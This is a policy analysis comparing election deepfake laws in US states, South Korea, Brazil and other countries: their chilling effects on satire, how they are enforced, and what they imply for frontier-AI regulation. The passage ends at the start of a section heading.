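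Minnesota's penalties are much heavier for politicians than for anyone else. Brown (2024) explains in *Minnesota 'Acting as a Ministry of Truth' With Anti-Deep Fake Law* that a candidate found guilty under the law must forfeit the nomination or office and is disqualified from later appointment to that office and others. Officials, rival candidates and the person depicted can also ask a judge to stop someone who seems about to break the law. Franson's lawyers described her re-election as virtually guaranteed, so she had very little to gain from a repost and could have lost her seat over it.

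A law can also deter lawful speech if people think it forbids more than it does. Brown warned that Minnesotans could face charges over absurd images, such as one of Trump embracing a pregnant Kamala Harris. That is doubtful, because the ban covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe, but anyone who trusted the warning would still have had reason to hold back. The state's own leaflet, which described the older and stricter rule, could have had a similar effect.

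### Why the parody label was hard to use

AB 2839 required its parody notice to be at least as large as any other text and, in a video, to stay on screen throughout.

The size rule was hardest on memes, which usually depend on a large caption. If a caption's letters were so large that only 16 characters fit on a line, the 11-word notice would need four lines at that size. If each line took up a tenth of the picture's height, the notice would cover 40% of the picture, not counting the caption. A video with no other text would have been easier to label because the notice only had to be easily readable.

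Audio had to include a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. If each reading took four seconds, a 12-second joke would have needed eight seconds of notices.

The Babylon Bee and Rickert argued that satire often works by making the audience briefly believe something and then laugh at having believed it. A notice at the start spoils that effect, whatever its size. An earlier draft of AB 2839 exempted satire, but the state senate removed the exemption in August 2024, after Governor Newsom said the Harris parody should be illegal.

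### What Rickert and Franson said they withheld

Rickert's account is the most specific. She discovered the Harris parody through a 17 September post in which Newsom announced that he had just made it illegal. She wanted to repost it and other Kohls videos, but did not. She also held back altered images of Harris in communist clothing, a fake video of Newsom endorsing Trump, and three altered images of Trump. She said she would have posted all of this immediately if not for AB 2839 and AB 2655.

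California argued before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that AB 2839 did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies. If that is correct, Rickert withheld satire that the law did not prohibit.

Her account has some weaknesses as evidence. Apart from Kohls' videos, her complaint links to six posts on X that she wanted to share. Four of them had been online for ten to thirty days when AB 2839 took effect. She may not have seen them before then, but if she did, something other than the law must have stopped her from sharing them at the time.

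Rickert may also be more cautious than most people because she has a law licence to protect. In 2022 the State Bar of California investigated her over a TikTok video about abortion. It closed the case after a month without penalty, but she rarely posted to her nearly 400,000 TikTok followers afterwards. This is good evidence that an investigation can deter speech for years even if it leads to no penalty.

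AB 2839 posed a legal threat only briefly. Judge Mendez blocked most of the law fifteen days after it took effect. Twenty days later, on 22 October and two weeks before the election, the state agreed that it could not enforce the law against Rickert or the Babylon Bee, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented them. Rickert later shared altered political content, including a video of an invented conversation between Trump and Barack Obama at Jimmy Carter's funeral. But the examples in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) all date from after the election, so they do not show how soon she resumed her usual posting.

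Franson's account is much less detailed. She shared the Harris parody with about 14,700 followers on 27 July 2024. Two days later she saw a post warning that sharing such content was illegal in Minnesota, and she raised the risk with her staff. In *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), she said the law deterred her from sharing AI content about Harris, Governor Tim Walz and her own opponent, but she did not identify any post she had withheld. She continued to share some kinds of altered images, including one she reposted on 16 September that showed Walz's forearms flying off as he waved, which no reasonable person would have believed was real.

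The complaint also says that other Republicans had posted less because of the law, but it names none of them. This is weak evidence, though politicians who could lose their seats would plausibly be careful. Franson had voted for the ban in 2023 because, she said, the same bill dealt with pornographic deepfakes.

Rickert and Franson made their statements under oath, but they also needed them for their lawsuits, because a plaintiff who has held back speech because of a law, or who plans to break it, has a better claim to standing. The people a law deters most are unlikely to appear in court, because suing is expensive and draws attention. The court records could therefore overstate the chilling effect on the plaintiffs and omit most of the effect on everyone else.

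### The satirists who kept publishing

The Babylon Bee said it was "unwilling to chill its own speech" and kept posting without the label. On 18 September, the day after AB 2839 took effect, it released a mock election advertisement for Newsom that had more than 36 million views a week later. It also published nine AI deepfakes of the governor under a headline saying they were illegal to share in California. The law seems to have led to more political deepfakes in this case.

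Kohls posted six advertisements parodying Harris during the 2024 campaign. He labeled them as parody but did not use the wording in California's law. The first one stayed online, and Elon Musk's repost passed 100 million views.

Those views are poor evidence about AB 2839, because the video appeared weeks before that law took effect. They are better evidence about Minnesota's ban, which was already in force, but Kohls was living abroad and a Minnesota prosecutor would have had trouble bringing him to court. The Minnesota courts also doubted that the ban threatened him. A local candidate who shared the same video took a greater risk.

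Kohls and the Babylon Bee also had advantages that most people who share a meme lack. They earn money from their audiences, legal groups represented them, and a dispute with a governor brought them publicity.

### Campaigns, broadcasters and platforms

Campaigns may also drop lawful AI content when a lawyer advises caution, but such advice is normally confidential. The closest public example is Dan Patrick's campaign in Texas, which removed its AI advertisements after a criminal complaint. The campaign said the advertisements were parody. If so, the complaint may have contributed to the removal of lawful satire, though bad publicity could also explain the removal.

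Under AB 2839, a broadcaster could air a paid deepfake without liability if it had rules consistent with the law and gave them to advertisers. A station worried about losing this protection might have rejected an advertisement it was unsure about, and the public would probably not have found out.

AB 2655 would have given platforms a reason to delete posts they were unsure about. Its challengers, including X and Rumble, argued that reviewers often lack the context to recognise satire. The Harris video, for instance, had "PARODY" in its title, but people could repost it without the title. The law was not yet in force during the campaign, so this effect on lawful speech is only a prediction.

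### Three reasons for withholding AI content

A fall in AI content after a law takes effect could have several causes, only some of which involve a loss of lawful speech.

| Why someone withholds it | Example | Likely result if a court blocks the law |
|---|---|---|
| The content is deceptive and the law forbids it | A campaign abandons a fake recording of a bribe | The recording might appear |
| The content is lawful but seems risky | Rickert does not share a parody | The parody would probably appear |
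| Voters dislike AI | A consultant uses an ordinary photograph | The consultant would still use the photograph |

Legislators wanted the effect in the first row, and the second row is the chilling effect. The third would exist without any law, but a disclosure law can strengthen it because voters who see a label learn about AI use they might not have noticed. When a campaign drops a harmless AI image to avoid the label, the law has caused the change even though the campaign is responding to voters' dislike of AI.

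The first two can be hard to tell apart. One of the images Rickert withheld showed Trump under arrest. California cited such pictures as examples of political deepfakes, so the state could have regarded her decision to withhold it as a success. Rickert considered the image a political argument and wanted to post it with a caption about "political retaliation". Mike Braun's altered photograph in Indiana is also hard to classify. It was lawful with the label but still misleading, so public debate lost little when he replaced it.

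### How researchers could measure a chilling effect

It is unclear whether any published study isolates the chilling effect of an election deepfake law. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates but counted AI content of every kind, so even a reliable drop in that content would not have shown whether deceptive attacks or harmless illustrations had disappeared.

AB 2839 offered unusually good conditions for testing whether such laws deter lawful speech, because it took effect suddenly and most of it was in force only briefly. If it deterred satirists, California accounts should have posted fewer AI parodies than accounts in states without a law for about two weeks, and then recovered.

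Suppose California accounts shared 200 parodies in the two weeks before the law and 190 while it applied, while accounts elsewhere went from 200 to 240 as the election approached. The law's estimated effect would be 50 fewer parodies, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown equally. Researchers would have to count original posts and reposts separately, since Rickert mostly refrained from reposting other people's work while the Babylon Bee made new jokes about the law. They would also need to know where users lived, which many do not reveal.

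Surveys could reach people who decided not to post. Researchers could ask the same creators, before and after a law took effect, which specific items they had withheld and why. Opponents of the law might exaggerate, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly divide creators into three groups, tell one about the law and another about voters' dislike of AI, and give the third neither message. They could then show everyone the same lawful parodies and ask which they would share. Comparing the first two groups with the third would separate fear of the law from fear of the audience, though only in what creators say they would do.

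## Election deepfake rules in South Korea, Brazil and other countries

South Korea's National Election Commission asked websites to delete 10,510 deepfake posts during the 2025 presidential election, while no American election deepfake law is known to have led to any removals in 2024. Rules clearly led to more removals where an election authority could demand them, but it is much less clear whether voters saw fewer deceptive deepfakes as a result. The Korean figures count deletion requests, including those for fan posts that were not meant to deceive, and don't show how many views posts had before they came down.

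### South Korea's 90-day ban

AI videos were a popular novelty in South Korea's 2022 presidential election. Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an AI avatar of him to give cheeky answers to voters' questions. That June, some candidates from his People Power Party used a similar avatar to make it look as if Yoon, by then president, had endorsed them for local office. The election commission could do little because the election law had no penalty for such videos.

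Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) describes how the ban came about. In November 2023 a parliamentary committee leaned towards allowing AI material if it carried a label. Jang Dong-hyeok, a member from Yoon's party, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee switched to a blanket ban before elections. Its members discussed California's older law, which had a 60-day window, but chose 90 days to match an existing rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. The length of the window therefore seems to have had little to do with how deepfakes spread.

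The result was Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $6,800 to $34,000), according to *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*, an article in the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보. Before the 90-day period, the same material is lawful if it is labeled as AI-generated.

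The Korean ban is broader than those in Texas and Minnesota. Prosecutors only have to show that the material was for campaigning, not that anyone meant to deceive voters or injure a candidate. The ban makes no exception for satire, and it also covers favorable deepfakes. In April 2025 the commission warned voters that they could be punished for posting a cloned voice or deepfake image of a candidate with a message of support. The pictures of Brooke West with two dogs led to an investigation in Oregon over a missing label. If AI made them, they could have been a crime in South Korea even with a label.

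The posting date matters as much in South Korea as in the United States. Christopher Kohls posted his Harris parody 102 days before the American election, so the Korean rule would at first have required only a label. Anyone who reposted it as campaign material from 7 August would have risked prosecution if officials thought it realistic enough.

The ban is especially risky for candidates. Under Korean election law, a winner fined 1 million won or more for an election offence loses the office, and the smallest fine under Article 82-8 is 10 million won.

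### How the commission enforces the ban

South Korea's election commission searches for deepfakes itself, whereas most American agencies depend on complaints from candidates. Since December 2025 it has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation. The team uses a detection program called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with an electronics research institute, because staff can no longer recognise many AI videos by eye. Staff have trouble finding material in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

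A detector can only help with the question of whether AI made something. Officials still have to decide whether a post is campaigning and whether a viewer could mistake it for reality. They then have several options:

- They can ask the website to delete the post. The act requires the operator to comply without delay, but the commission cannot delete anything itself, which Asia Business Daily describes as a limitation of the system.
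- They can warn the person responsible or ask that person to comply with the law.
- They can ask the police or prosecutors to investigate, or file a criminal complaint if they believe they already have evidence of a crime.

The commission does not bring charges. In 2026 the police investigated all election crimes themselves for the first time, with 2,096 dedicated officers at 279 police offices. Prosecutors had until 3 December, six months after the vote, to indict anyone.

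The table compares the three national elections held under the ban.

| | General election, April 2024 | Presidential election, June 2025 | Local elections, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 384 | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| Warnings | 1 | Not known | 32 by 20 May |
| Commission complaints and requests for investigation | None reported | Action against 3 people | 3 by 20 May |
| People the police investigated | Not known | 26 | 87 |
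| People the police sent to prosecutors | Not known | 3 | 26 |

### The rise in deletion requests

The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, 72 days before the general election. By 16 February the commission had found 129 illegal deepfakes, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). By the day before the vote the total was 387. The commission requested deletion in 384 of these cases, requested compliance with the law in two and issued a warning in one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*.

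The commission therefore found about seven deepfakes a day in the first 19 days and about five a day after that, though campaigning normally intensifies as a vote approaches. People may have stopped posting deepfakes as they heard about the ban, or the commission may have started by clearing up posts that were already online when the ban took effect. The difference is too small to tell which explanation is right.

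If the rules deterred deepfakes, the effect did not last. The commission made 27 times as many requests in the 2025 presidential election, even though the campaign was unusually short because the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office in April. The commission's special team began work on 9 April, 55 days before the vote. If the commission made nearly all its requests in that period, it averaged about 190 a day.

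The pace was similar in 2026. The total rose from 8,832 on 20 May to 10,319 on 27 May, or about 212 a day. At that rate, it would have reached about 11,800 by election day. The 27 May count is from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

Figures that the commission gave to National Assembly member Jung Heeyong support the earlier totals. They show 10,898 deepfake posts across the four national elections from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting the 10,510 from 2025 leaves 388 for the other three elections, one more than the 387 from 2024.

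No change in the law between 2024 and 2025 explains the increase. AI tools became better and much easier to use. When the commission issued its warning in April 2025, many Koreans were using AI to turn their profile pictures into drawings in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The commission may also have searched more thoroughly.

### Investigations and prosecutions

Far fewer people faced a criminal investigation. Police investigated 87 people for illegal campaigning with deepfakes in the 2026 local elections and sent 26 of them to prosecutors, according to final police figures reported in 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. That is about one person for every 400 deletion requests, compared with one for every 3,500 in 2025. Some people probably posted many deepfakes, so these ratios overstate how many offenders escaped.

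The commission does not seem to have started most of the police cases. By 20 May 2026 it had filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation. Two weeks later, police were handling 32 deepfake cases involving 51 people, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen cases involved altered video, fifteen images and one a voice. The number of people rose to 87 after the vote, so much of the criminal enforcement came too late to affect what voters saw.

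It is also unclear how many of the 26 went to trial. 윤 (2026), in *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*, reports that prosecutors indicted 1,947 people over the 2026 elections, including 138 winners. Of those indicted, 254 faced charges in the false propaganda category, but the published totals do not list deepfakes separately.

In one well-documented case, Park Seong-jin, who was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-generated presenter said that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. On 9 February 2026, the commission filed a complaint accusing him of using a deepfake to spread false information. The vote was 114 days away, so the labelling rule applied instead of the 90-day ban. Park withdrew his candidacy two weeks after the complaint.

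Korea JoongAng Daily cannot be literally right when it describes the complaint against Park as the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions became law. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes action against three people during the presidential campaign, and the police figures also show that three people were sent to prosecutors over that election. The Park complaint may have been the first over material posted before the 90-day period, or the first of the 2026 campaign.

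MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) makes a similar claim about two people in North Gyeongsang Province, whom a local branch of the commission fined 5 million won each. Criminal fines under the ban start at 10 million won, so these were probably administrative fines, perhaps for a missing label.

In the 2026 race for governor of South Gyeongsang, police investigated claims that one candidate's campaign had made and distributed deepfakes to defame an opponent, and they suspected that public officials were involved, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026). If the allegations are true, the penalties did not deter a campaign that had a lot to lose and almost certainly knew about the law.

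Even so, 26 people sent to prosecutors is far more than in the American states. The ban explains only part of this difference, because South Korea enforces all its election laws aggressively. Police investigated 8,192 people over the 2026 elections, about 1% of them for deepfakes and 2,546 for false propaganda, an older category that doesn't require AI. A state that copied Article 82-8 but had no officers assigned to election crime would probably see results closer to Michigan's single complaint.

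### Why many takedowns do not show a large effect

The law probably caused the removals that followed Korea's deletion requests, because those requests were official demands under a statute. American takedowns in 2024 did not follow such demands. Most websites seem to have complied with the Korean requests. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that 11,105 of the 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds that the commission found in the four elections, or about 4%, were still online in early 2026. On X and on Meta's platforms, the share was roughly one in ten. If websites treated deepfakes like other illegal posts, they removed about 10,000 of the 10,898.

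But removing a post protects voters only if it happens before they see it. Korean websites took an average of 3.5 days to delete illegal posts, and foreign ones took 13.6 days. These averages also cover all violations, and a few very slow cases may have raised them. At the average speed for foreign platforms, a post reported ten days before the vote would have stayed up until after the election.

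Suppose a post's daily views fall by half every two days. Deleting it after 3.5 days would prevent about 30% of its total views, and deleting it after 13.6 days would prevent less than 1%, but each deletion would count as one successful takedown.

The image that caused the most argument in May 2026 showed a man from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, the party's leader, who was running for parliament. Thousands of people had seen the image before it emerged that it was AI-generated. Cho's campaign denied making it. The picture seems to have been harmless, so removing it, however quickly, would have done little to protect voters.

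South Korea's ban covers flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones, and takedown totals count a flattering picture the same as a fabricated confession to a crime. The totals therefore don't show whether the commission spent most of its time on damaging lies or on fans' tributes, although its staff say people often complain about the removal of posts made "out of fan support". In the American sample from the Purdue database, realistic deepfakes that flattered their subjects were almost as common as realistic ones that attacked them.

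The totals also depend on how hard the commission looks. A larger team would probably find more deepfakes even if people posted no more of them. If the law deterred everyone, the commission would find none, which would look like failure. The rise from 384 requests to 10,510 could reflect much better enforcement, more people ignoring the law, or both.

To show that the ban had an effect, researchers would have to study the posts people saw. They could take a random sample of election posts, weighted by views, and measure what share were realistic deepfakes. They could then compare that share just before and after 5 March 2026, when labelled deepfakes, which had been lawful until then, became illegal. If the share of views going to such deepfakes dropped sharply that week while other AI content stayed level, the ban would be the likely reason. The commission could also publish how many views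 each post had before it was removed. Researchers could use those figures to estimate what the takedowns prevented, even without knowing how many people the law deterred.

### Removal of lawful posts

The Korean system makes it easy to remove too much content. In April 2025 the commission met the operators of the country's main portals and online communities, including Naver and Kakao. It told them that an election deepfake breaks the law if there is any possibility that voters will misunderstand it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Article 82-8 is narrower and covers material that is hard to distinguish from reality. Almost any parody could mislead somebody, and some readers have taken stories from the Babylon Bee, a satire site, for real news.

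Ministers have also described the ban loosely. Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) quotes the interior minister as saying that election campaigns using AI are illegal whether or not they carry a label. During the 90 days, this is true of realistic deepfakes but not of AI cartoons. A website operator who hears this has little reason to defend a user's post, since keeping it up risks a dispute with the state and deleting it does the operator almost no harm.

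Detection programs add to the risk by flagging some genuine videos as deepfakes. Suppose the commission checks 100,000 election videos, of which 5,000 are AI-made, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the AI-made and the genuine videos. It would flag 4,750 deepfakes and 4,750 genuine videos, so half of the flagged videos would be real. Staff would catch some of the mistakes, but they use the program because they cannot always tell by eye. Aegis may be more accurate than this, and staff may run it only on videos that already look suspicious. Either would reduce the number of false alarms.

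The best evidence of wrongful deletion requests comes from a case unrelated to deepfakes. On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, Daejeon's election commission asked the operator of a women's online community to delete three posts. It said they broke a rule against insulting a sex or region in connection with a party or candidate. One post criticised journalists for giving more attention to two female candidates' criminal records than to those of other candidates. Another condemned a man who had thrown a stone at a party member campaigning for a female candidate.

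The operator sued. In *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), South Korea's Supreme Court held that none of the three posts had broken the rule. They contained crude insults, but those that demeaned a sex were aimed at journalists, a stone-thrower and other people, not a party or candidate. A post urging people to vote against left-wing parties also used a derogatory name for a party, but the court held that this was a general insult and did not demean either sex. It overturned the lower court's ruling for the commission and sent the case back.

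The decision came on 11 December 2025, more than five and a half years after the election. Someone whose deepfake parody was wrongly removed could wait about as long for a ruling, because the commission now uses much the same procedure for deepfakes. The case does not show how often the commission makes mistakes. A lack of lawsuits would be poor evidence that its other requests were correct, because few people would spend years in court over a forum post.

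Open Net Korea, a group that campaigns for free expression online, filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025 (*Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions*, 2025). The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled yet. A ban this broad would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny in the United States, though it would avoid one of the objections to California's law because it covers both flattering and hostile deepfakes.

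Some Korean politicians object to the ban on more practical grounds. AI can make campaigning much cheaper, which matters most to candidates who cannot afford a film crew. These politicians also consider it unrealistic to police everything that supporters make on their own. The legislators who wrote the ban had discussed the possible savings before they decided to prohibit realistic AI material.

### Brazil's electoral courts

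In Brazil, judges regulate election deepfakes. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes detailed rules for them and heads the courts that settle electoral disputes. Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns, so the TSE regulated it by resolution in February 2024 (Santano, 2025, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*). The rules applied to that October's municipal elections.

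The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) combines a ban with a labelling rule. Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI to create, replace, merge or alter images or sounds if they disclose it prominently. Article 9-C bans deepfakes that imitate a person's face or voice to help or harm a candidate, even if that person agrees. The California candidate with laryngitis who openly campaigned with a clone of his own voice would have broken this rule. Campaigns must also identify chatbots and avatars, according to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site.

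A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose the office, which is a much greater threat than most American fines. Under the resolution, candidates are also expected to check what they publish, and a court can consider whether the electoral authorities or other reliable sources had already published a correction.

Campaigns may struggle to tell which of the two rules applies. Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar material inconsistently. A deepfake used to mean an existing video that someone had altered, for example by replacing a face. Generative AI can now produce the same scene without an original video, so material that looks identical to a voter might count as a banned deepfake or as synthetic content that needs only a label.

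Electoral courts can act quickly. In disputes over campaign advertising, the accused normally has two days to respond, and the judge is supposed to decide within a day after that. The judge can also order a provisional removal before hearing from the accused. By comparison, Colorado took 112 days to announce a ruling on Cathy Kipp's complaint.

The best-known fake of Brazil's 2024 municipal elections was a forged medical report that did not need AI. Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, posted it two days before the first round to suggest that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used cocaine. An electoral judge ordered the posts removed the next day. Boulos reached the second round and Marçal did not. The order shows that a court can intervene before a vote, but by then many people had seen the report and journalists had already exposed the forgery.

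Regional electoral courts also ruled on deepfakes under the new resolution that year. Their decisions help show how judges understood the ban, for instance whether they required a deepfake to be capable of harming the election. They do not show how many deepfakes the ban prevented, because courts hear only the disputes that someone brings, which leaves out campaigns that obeyed the ban and deepfakes that nobody reported.

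The resolution also makes platforms liable if they fail to immediately remove certain illegal material, including deepfakes, during the election period. Some Brazilian lawyers argued that this conflicted with Article 19 of the country's 2014 internet law, which generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The dispute resembled the one over Section 230 in California, but the TSE's rule was in effect for the 2024 elections, while AB 2655 never applied to an election.

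Google made the clearest change of any company when it stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil in May 2024, as the new election rules came into force. Itabira Online, a local news site, reports that Google attributed the decision to the TSE's resolutions. No American deepfake law had such a visible effect on a platform in 2024. But the resolutions regulated much more than deepfakes, including false claims and advertising in general, so the withdrawal should not be attributed to the deepfake ban alone. It removed lawful, honest advertisements along with deceptive ones, and candidates lost a way to reach voters.

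For the 2026 general election, the TSE added a stricter rule for the days around the vote. O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that during this period nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The ban appears to cover even labelled content.

This rule covers the eve of the vote, when removal works worst because even a judge who acts within a day may be too late. It is also easier to apply, because a platform or judge only has to decide whether the content is new, uses AI and shows a candidate or public figure, not whether it is likely to deceive. It is unclear how well the Brazilian rule worked in October 2026, and a count of removals would not show this, for the same reasons as in South Korea.

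### Shorter deadlines and narrower powers

Taiwan relied partly on a general law against election falsehoods. Anyone who spreads a falsehood to get a candidate elected or defeated faces up to five years in prison if it is likely to harm the public or another person, according to *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a guide from Taiwan's top prosecution office (最高檢察署). The law covers text, pictures, recordings and speeches, whether or not AI made them. The guide's example is a fake photograph that briefly pushed down American share prices in May 2023 by showing an explosion at the Pentagon. Most American deepfake laws would not cover such a picture even during a campaign, because it shows no candidate.

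Amendments in 2023 raised the maximum sentence to seven years if the falsehood is a deepfake, and gave candidates a way to have one removed. A candidate first asks the police to examine the recording. If the police conclude it is a deepfake, the candidate can send their finding to the broadcaster or platform, which has two days to take the recording down or restrict access to it. The examination takes time, but it reduces the risk of removing a genuine recording because a politician calls it fake, as Oregon Democrats did in 2026.

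India's Election Commission set a much shorter deadline, but only for political parties. On 6 May 2024, during a general election that ran from 19 April to 1 June, it told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. A party can meet such a deadline more easily than a platform because it controls its own accounts and usually knows where a video came from. But the instruction did not apply to anonymous supporters, so a party could still rely on them to spread a deepfake.

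In October 2024, Singapore passed a ban on publishing realistic AI-generated or digitally altered material in which a candidate says or does something that did not happen. The ban applies from the formal start of an election until the polls close. Officials can order individuals and platforms to remove such material, and a social media company that refuses can be fined up to 1 million Singapore dollars. The ban first applied to a general election in 2025, for the 18 days up to the vote on 3 May. No removal order under it seems to have become public, which is hard to interpret, like the lack of American prosecutions. The government did order Meta to block several posts by foreigners during the campaign, but under older rules on foreign election advertising.

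The European Union asks platforms to manage risks but sets no deadline for removing individual posts. In March 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its recommendations include clear labels on deepfakes. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how companies can meet their duties under the Digital Services Act, which carries fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok over Romania's presidential election. The investigation concerned the platform's content recommendations and its handling of political advertisements, not deepfakes in particular.

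| Place | Rule | Who acts | Deadline for removal | Known actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ban for 90 days; label required earlier | Election commission, police, prosecutors | Without delay after a request | 384 deletion requests in 2024, 10,510 in 2025, 10,319 by 27 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Ban on deepfakes; label on other AI content | Electoral courts | Immediately, or as the judge orders | Court orders in individual cases; no known national total |
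| Taiwan | Longer sentences for deepfakes; removal at a candidate's request | Police, candidates, platforms | Two days after a request | No known total |
| India | Instruction to parties | Election commission, parties | Three hours after a party learns of it | No known total |
| Singapore | Ban from the start of the election until polls close | Election officials | Set in each order | No order reported in 2025 |
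| European Union | Guidelines for large platforms | European Commission, platforms | None | Investigation of TikTok, not about deepfakes in particular |
| United Kingdom | No election deepfake law | Platforms, and police under older laws | None | Not applicable |

Governments that publish their totals look more active in the table. South Korea appears far more active than Brazil largely because one commission counts every request, while Brazil's decisions come from many courts. The deadlines are not directly comparable either. India's three-hour deadline starts when a party learns of a deepfake, but Taiwan's two-day deadline starts only after the police have examined the recording and the candidate has contacted the platform.

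### The United Kingdom as a comparison

The United Kingdom held a general election on 4 July 2024 without an election deepfake law, though older laws could apply, including a ban on false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of deepfakes or other AI disinformation during the campaign. They found a combined 11 in that summer's European Parliament and French elections, where the EU's guidelines applied.

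A gap of five cases between such different elections is not evidence that the guidelines worked. The British count is more useful for checking claims about South Korea's quiet election in April 2024. If a country without a ban also had few prominent deepfakes that year, the ban is not needed to explain why South Korea had few. American states with and without laws also had similar experiences.

The British total of 16 is not comparable to South Korea's 387, because the researchers counted only cases that had gone viral, while the Korean commission counted every illegal post it found, however few people had seen it. No British authority was searching for AI pictures of candidates posted by their supporters. If one had been, it would probably have found hundreds, and the United Kingdom's deepfake problem would have appeared much bigger even though the posts online were the same.

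## Implications for the design of frontier-AI laws

The election deepfake laws suggest that an AI law changes little unless someone is assigned to look for violations. This matters even more for frontier-AI laws, which place duties on developers of the most capable AI models, because outsiders can see a political advertisement but not a company's internal safety tests. The deepfake laws' defeats in court are less relevant because judges objected mainly to restrictions on political speech, while frontier-AI laws mostly regulate how a few companies build and release products. But frontier-AI laws also require companies to publish information, and companies have already challenged similar requirements in court.

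### The laws and bills in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published before Illinois' governor signed that state's bill, lists much that the three have in common: safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

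| Law or bill | Who has duties | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
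| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Documentation and a summary of training data; for the most capable, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the US Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Outside verification and government approval before release | Same |
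| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | Same |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for providers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later.

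The last three rows are proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

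Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends in early January, and any of the three that has not passed by then will need a sponsor to introduce it again.

### A few known companies instead of many speakers

An election deepfake law applies to almost anyone who can post a video, while frontier-AI laws apply to very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

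Frontier developers will probably obey duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report with each model, even if the fines are small. They have lawyers, reporters cover them closely, and their rivals know the rules. This makes them more like Mike Braun's campaign, which quickly added the label Indiana required, than like the little-known candidates who labelled almost nothing.

A few rich companies can also resist a law more effectively than thousands of local candidates can, because they can afford to sue before it takes effect and to lobby for its repeal.

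Deepfake laws restrict political speech, while a duty to test a model or protect it from theft regulates conduct. Courts usually judge rules on conduct far more leniently. A developer could still argue that publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is speech, since courts have treated some computer code as speech.

### Who would find violations

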